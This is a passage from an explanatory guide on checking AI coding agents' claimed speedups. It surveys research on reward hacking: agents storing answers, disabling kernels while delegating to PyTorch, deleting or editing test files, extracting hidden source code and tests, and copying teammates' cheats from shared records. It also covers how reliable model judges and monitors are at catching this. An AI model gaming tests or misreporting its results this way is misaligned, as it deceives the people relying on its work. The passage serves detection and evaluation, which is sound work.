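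The 1.8x result also has to go through the acceptance run, with the same correctness tests and side conditions as a 2.05x result. Otherwise an agent could get a false figure accepted by claiming a smaller speedup. If the extra speed is worth the expense, the owner can give the submitted version and its explanation to a second agent to improve. If that agent reaches 2.1x under the same rules, the first agent stopped too soon.

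## Judging a claimed result: checks, their error rates, and what to do with a gamed run

When an agent finishes work on the report generator, the owner gets a program, a claimed speedup and a transcript, which is the record of the agent's steps. The criterion defines success, but someone still has to find out whether the claim is true. From cheapest to dearest, the owner can:

1. Compare the claim with the achievable limit, which takes a few minutes of arithmetic.
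2. Repeat the measurement in the acceptance run, which takes machine time but little work.
3. Test whether the submitted code did the work, for example by disabling it and seeing whether the output survives.
4. Read the changes to the code and the transcript.
5. Ask a second model to look for gaming, and follow up whatever it flags.
6. Have an expert decide.

The owner can reject a program that falls below the bar in the acceptance run, whatever the cause. Clearing the bar isn't enough to accept a program, because its speed may still depend on something that production won't reproduce. An owner with hundreds of submissions should run the second model on them first, so that people have to read only what it flags.

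### Claims that are too fast

Hari and colleagues use a kernel's shortest possible running time both to guide their agents and to catch gaming. Their system, from March 2026, flags any kernel that runs more than 10% below this limit, a margin that allows for measurement error. They calculate the limit for 16-bit arithmetic so that a kernel isn't flagged merely for using lower precision. The check requires no knowledge of the exploit, whereas a detector built around known exploits will miss new ones.

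The system misses modest fakes, however. The kernel used earlier to illustrate the limit had a baseline of 1.5 ms and could not run in less than 0.6 ms. The system would flag only times below 0.54 ms, a speedup of about 2.8x, so a faked 2.1x speedup would pass.

Hari and colleagues therefore add two other detectors. A language model compares the kernel's code with the original program and a description of the kernel's task, then labels it as clean, having minor issues or gaming. Another program searches the profiler's log and flags submissions in which every kernel came from a standard library. Without this filtering, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high.

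An owner can notice an impossible speedup only if the harness reports its size. METR could look for unusually high scores on RE-Bench but not on HCAST, where scores are capped at 1 and a faked result looks the same as a legitimate success. A 2x speedup target causes the same problem if the harness prints only "passed", because a 40x speedup from stored answers then looks the same as a legitimate 2.3x speedup.

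A cap still makes large fakes less rewarding, as in the payoff example. The owner can use the capped speedup for the decision and have the harness also log the uncapped one. But an agent that needs only 2.05x has no reason to fake 40x, so the log will mostly expose careless fakes.

### Did the submitted code do the work?

A program can produce the right output while its new code contributes nothing. Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *KernelGenBench*, check for this with a replay test. The benchmark asks models to write kernels for 210 operations in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. The test has four steps:

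1. Run the submission normally and save its output.
2. Replace the kernel in memory with a function that does nothing.
3. Run the submission again on the same inputs.
4. Compare the outputs. If they are identical, the kernel did not produce the result.

One submission defined a kernel for a function used in training ranking models but got its answer from PyTorch's existing version, so disabling the kernel would not have changed the answer. Zang and colleagues also scan the code for forbidden calls and, on Nvidia hardware, use a profiler to check that a Triton kernel ran. Together, these checks caught 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per operation and 30 when they had up to five.

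The replay test shows only that the kernel contributed to the output. In another submission, the kernel did part of the calculation and PyTorch did the rest. That submission would pass the replay test, because disabling its kernel would change the output, but the scan for forbidden calls caught it.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six hacks that appeared while a model was learning to write kernels. The replay test should expose four: calling the original operation, ignoring the kernel's result, placing the kernel in a branch that never runs, and never calling the kernel. It would probably miss a fifth, in which PyTorch computes the answer and the new kernel only copies it to the output, because without the kernel there would be no output. The sixth combines the result with values that leave it unchanged, and whether the test exposes it depends on how the model wrote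 the code.

The replay test can also wrongly flag an honest kernel. If the output memory still holds the correct answer from the normal run, the disabled kernel will appear to produce it again. The harness should clear that memory before the replay, as it should before any timed run.

The same idea works for ordinary programs. To check the report generator, the owner can block its access to the database and request reports that the agent used in its own tests. A program that builds reports from the database can't produce them, so one that still returns finished reports must have stored them.

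### How reliable are model judges?

METR compared two ways of finding gamed runs among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs on RE-Bench. A filter picked out unusually high scores, and a monitor, a second model, read the transcripts and reported suspected cheating. Both methods found the same two real cases. The monitor found two more that the filter missed, and the filter found one that the monitor missed.

The filter found three of the five known cases and the monitor found four. If the two methods missed cases independently, the best estimate would be six cases in total, including one that neither found. Five cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the methods may well miss the same subtle hacks. METR concluded that its counts of gaming could be far too low, although it had spent little time improving the monitor and thought a much better one was feasible.

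Both methods also raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose which runs people should read. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that in its later evaluation of GPT-5, METR found gaming in 18 of 789 runs, and that METR's detector had a miss rate of 16.7% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. At those rates, the detector would catch 15 of the 18 gamed runs and wrongly flag about 35 of the 771 honest ones, so only about 30% of the flagged runs would be gamed. Reading about 50 flagged runs is still much less work than reading all 789, but rejecting every flagged run would penalise more than twice as many honest runs as gamed ones.

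A model's private reasoning can provide further evidence of gaming. OpenAI ran a METR classifier on the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3 and sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random others. METR confirmed that the suspicious cases contained reasoning about gaming. Ten random cases are too few to show how many the classifier missed, and most owners can't see a commercial model's full reasoning.

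EvilGenie compares model judges with held-out tests and a check for edited test files. Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and change. They withheld up to 30% of each problem's tests. Nine problems had ambiguous tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several correct answers. People then reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged.

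The judges saw the problem and the final program, but not the tests. Their errors on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code were:

| Judge | Clear problems: false alarms | Clear problems: missed hacks | Ambiguous problems: false alarms | Ambiguous problems: missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
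| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The clear problems contained only four confirmed hacks, and a judge with a true detection rate of about 50% could find all four by chance. This is weak evidence for Gabor and colleagues' claim that the judges are highly effective in clear cases. People also reviewed few of the submissions that no method had flagged, so some hacks may have gone unnoticed. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a test with a wrong expected answer. Without seeing the test, the judge could easily mistake code written to produce that answer for an honest error. An owner should therefore give the judge the tests as well as the code.

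Held-out tests gave a less clear signal of gaming. Across all three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Of these 14, seven were hacks, three used a rule of thumb that didn't solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked a special case. Another three programs, all by Claude Code, relied on a rule of thumb but passed every test because the tests covered too little.

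The check for edited files was the least useful. On the clear problems it flagged six programs, all written by Gemini, and all six were correct. In five of these cases, Gemini had deleted the test files after passing the tests. The check can't detect hardcoded answers, because an agent can add those without editing the tests.

These results come from short contest problems. Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder in large codebases, and they note that the judges in ImpossibleBench did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on contest problems.

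A second judge can catch what the first misses if the two work independently, as they did when Zhang and colleagues audited KernelBench kernels. A flag from either judge is a reason to read the code, but flags from both aren't proof, because both models can be wrong about the same code.

### When an expert has to decide

PERFOPT-Bench (Cui et al., July 2026) tested seven agents once on each of 12 tasks, giving 84 results. An automatic screen flagged possible shortcuts, and a performance expert reviewed suspicious cases using the hidden tests, timing logs, code and transcripts.

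The audit identified seven shortcuts, with raw speedups as high as 492.8x. Six came from the two agents that ran GPT-5.5 and one from an agent that ran Kimi K2.6. The researchers don't treat these counts as rates, because the audit covered only suspicious results and a modest fake speedup could have escaped it. They also acknowledge that a single expert made the decisions and that some borderline cases remain open to interpretation.

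The expert's main task was to decide which optimisations are legitimate, and the answer can be quite specific. For example, one rule in Cui and colleagues' revised task instructions requires a lookup table to return values that the program stored, instead of deriving them from the keys. Deriving them could be a clever way to save memory in a program whose values always follow from the keys, but it would be wrong in a general-purpose table.

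The target's stated purpose settles many of these questions. When it doesn't, the expert should see the criterion as well as the code.

### Four submissions for the report generator

Suppose four agents work separately on the report generator and claim speedups of 2.3x, 1.8x, 40x and 2.1x. The bar is 2.05x. Fetching the data takes 20 seconds per report, and the database can serve four reports at a time. Even if drawing the charts took no time, the program would still need an average of 5 seconds per report, down from 60, so the speedup can't exceed 12x.

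| Check | Claim of 2.3x | Claim of 1.8x | Claim of 40x | Claim of 2.1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 12x | Below | Below | Above | Below |
| Acceptance run | 2.3x | 1.8x | 1.0x | 1.9x |
| Old test reports with the database blocked | No reports | No reports | Finished reports | No reports |
| Code and transcript | Faster chart code | Faster chart code, as described | Saved reports | Faster chart code |
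| Decision | Accept | Accept as an honest miss | Reject | Bar missed; look for the cause |

The 2.3x program passes the first three checks. A second model flags it because its table of exchange rates looks like a stored answer. The owner reads the code and finds that the program reuses the rates only within one night, which the criterion allows. The flag was a false alarm, and the owner doesn't need an expert. The 600 reports now take about 4 hours and 21 minutes.

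The 1.8x program misses the bar, but the acceptance run confirms the speedup that the agent claimed, and the profiler confirms its explanation.

A 40x speedup would mean 1.5 seconds per report, far below the estimated minimum of 5 seconds. A better query might fetch the data faster than estimated, so the owner runs the other checks too. The agent had measured the same reports repeatedly, and its program saved them on the first run. The acceptance run uses new reports, so the program has no saved copies and falls back on the old method, with a speedup of 1.0x. Some agents in *SOL-ExecBench* did much the same with real kernels. They computed the result during the correctness check, stored it and returned it during the timed runs, recognising the input by its memory address.

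The drop from 2.1x to 1.9x is harder to explain. The acceptance run covers eight sets of reports, and the speedup varies by 3% from set to set, so the average has a standard error of about 1.1%. If the true speedup were 2.1x, a result of 1.9x would be nine standard errors below it. The agent probably didn't report a lucky reading, because if the true speedup were 1.9x, the best of 20 single readings would reach 2.1x less than 1% of the time.

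The owner can look for the cause by running the program on the clean server with the agent's own test reports. If the speedup returns to 2.1x, the program suits those reports better than others. If it stays at 1.9x, something in the agent's working environment, such as files left in memory by earlier runs, probably favoured the new program. Neither result would prove gaming. The program misses the bar either way, but at 1.9x the night's work takes about 5 hours and 16 minutes, which may still be useful.

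### How to score a gamed run

The owner also has to decide how a gamed run counts in any overall result. Suppose an agent does 20 jobs, and it meets the target honestly in 10, misses it in 4 and games it in 6. Its success rate is 50% if the owner counts the gamed runs as failures, 71% if the owner discards them and 80% if the owner counts them as successes.

METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffolding. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

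| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's ability. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and counting them as successes gave a value far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

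Discarding gamed runs favours the agent if gaming is more common on tasks that it can't do honestly. Counting them as failures can be biased against the agent, because it might have managed some of the tasks without cheating. Results from PERFOPT-Bench show that both can happen. Cui and colleagues threw out the seven gamed results and reran the tasks with instructions that banned the shortcuts. One task still had no valid result. The agents achieved honest speedups of more than 10x on three of the others and 1.2x or less on the remaining three.

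When deciding whether to accept a result, the owner should count a gamed run as a failure, since it didn't produce a usable program. To find out what the agent can do, the owner should rerun the task with the shortcut blocked, or at least report how the result changes under different ways of scoring the gamed run. A rerun gives the agent another chance to pass by luck, so it should count towards the fixed number of acceptance runs.

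### Keeping shortcuts out of shared records

Rejecting a gamed program may not be enough if other agents can still see it. Hari and colleagues found that once an agent had gamed a problem, its later attempts tended to inherit the exploit. The researchers labelled these inherited cases separately and also excluded them from the results. An owner who finds a gamed version should therefore return to the last clean version and check everything built since.

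Shortcuts can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions prohibited writing special code for the test inputs and told them to report tasks they couldn't complete. In most experiments, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code.

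Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for those that saw only honest work.

Labelling a cheat "rejected" reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and learn the method from the code. Learning from the code would explain why they copied rejected cheats, since an agent whose honest attempts keep failing can see from the record how to pass the test.

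The wording of the acceptance rule affected how many agents cheated even when the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated in that case, but 30 of 68 did when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. An owner should instead tell the agents that a separate measurement decides whether their code is accepted.

The high rates may not carry over to ordinary work, because honest agents in these experiments could never pass and the researcher usually planted the first cheat. The effect varied by model and problem. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 17% to 58%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% within a few rounds on one problem, while none of 3,055 agents cheated on another.

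Even so, the results support keeping new code out of a shared record until it has passed hidden tests. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the copying, but the low rate among agents that saw only honest work suggests it would help. An owner who wants to keep rejected code as evidence can store it where only reviewers have access.

Warnings work best before anyone accepts the cheat. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted". A similar note placed in the record above the honest agent's own code made almost no difference.

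Starting the next task with a fresh agent also helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39% if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the predecessor's first record had been empty.

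Agents can still benefit from one another's work. In a small experiment by Cui and colleagues, an agent summarized what it had tried, and a fresh session continued from its code. The speedup rose in all eight trials, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48, though some of this may reflect the extra working time. If the first agent's code contains a shortcut, the next one inherits it, so the owner should check the code before handing it on.
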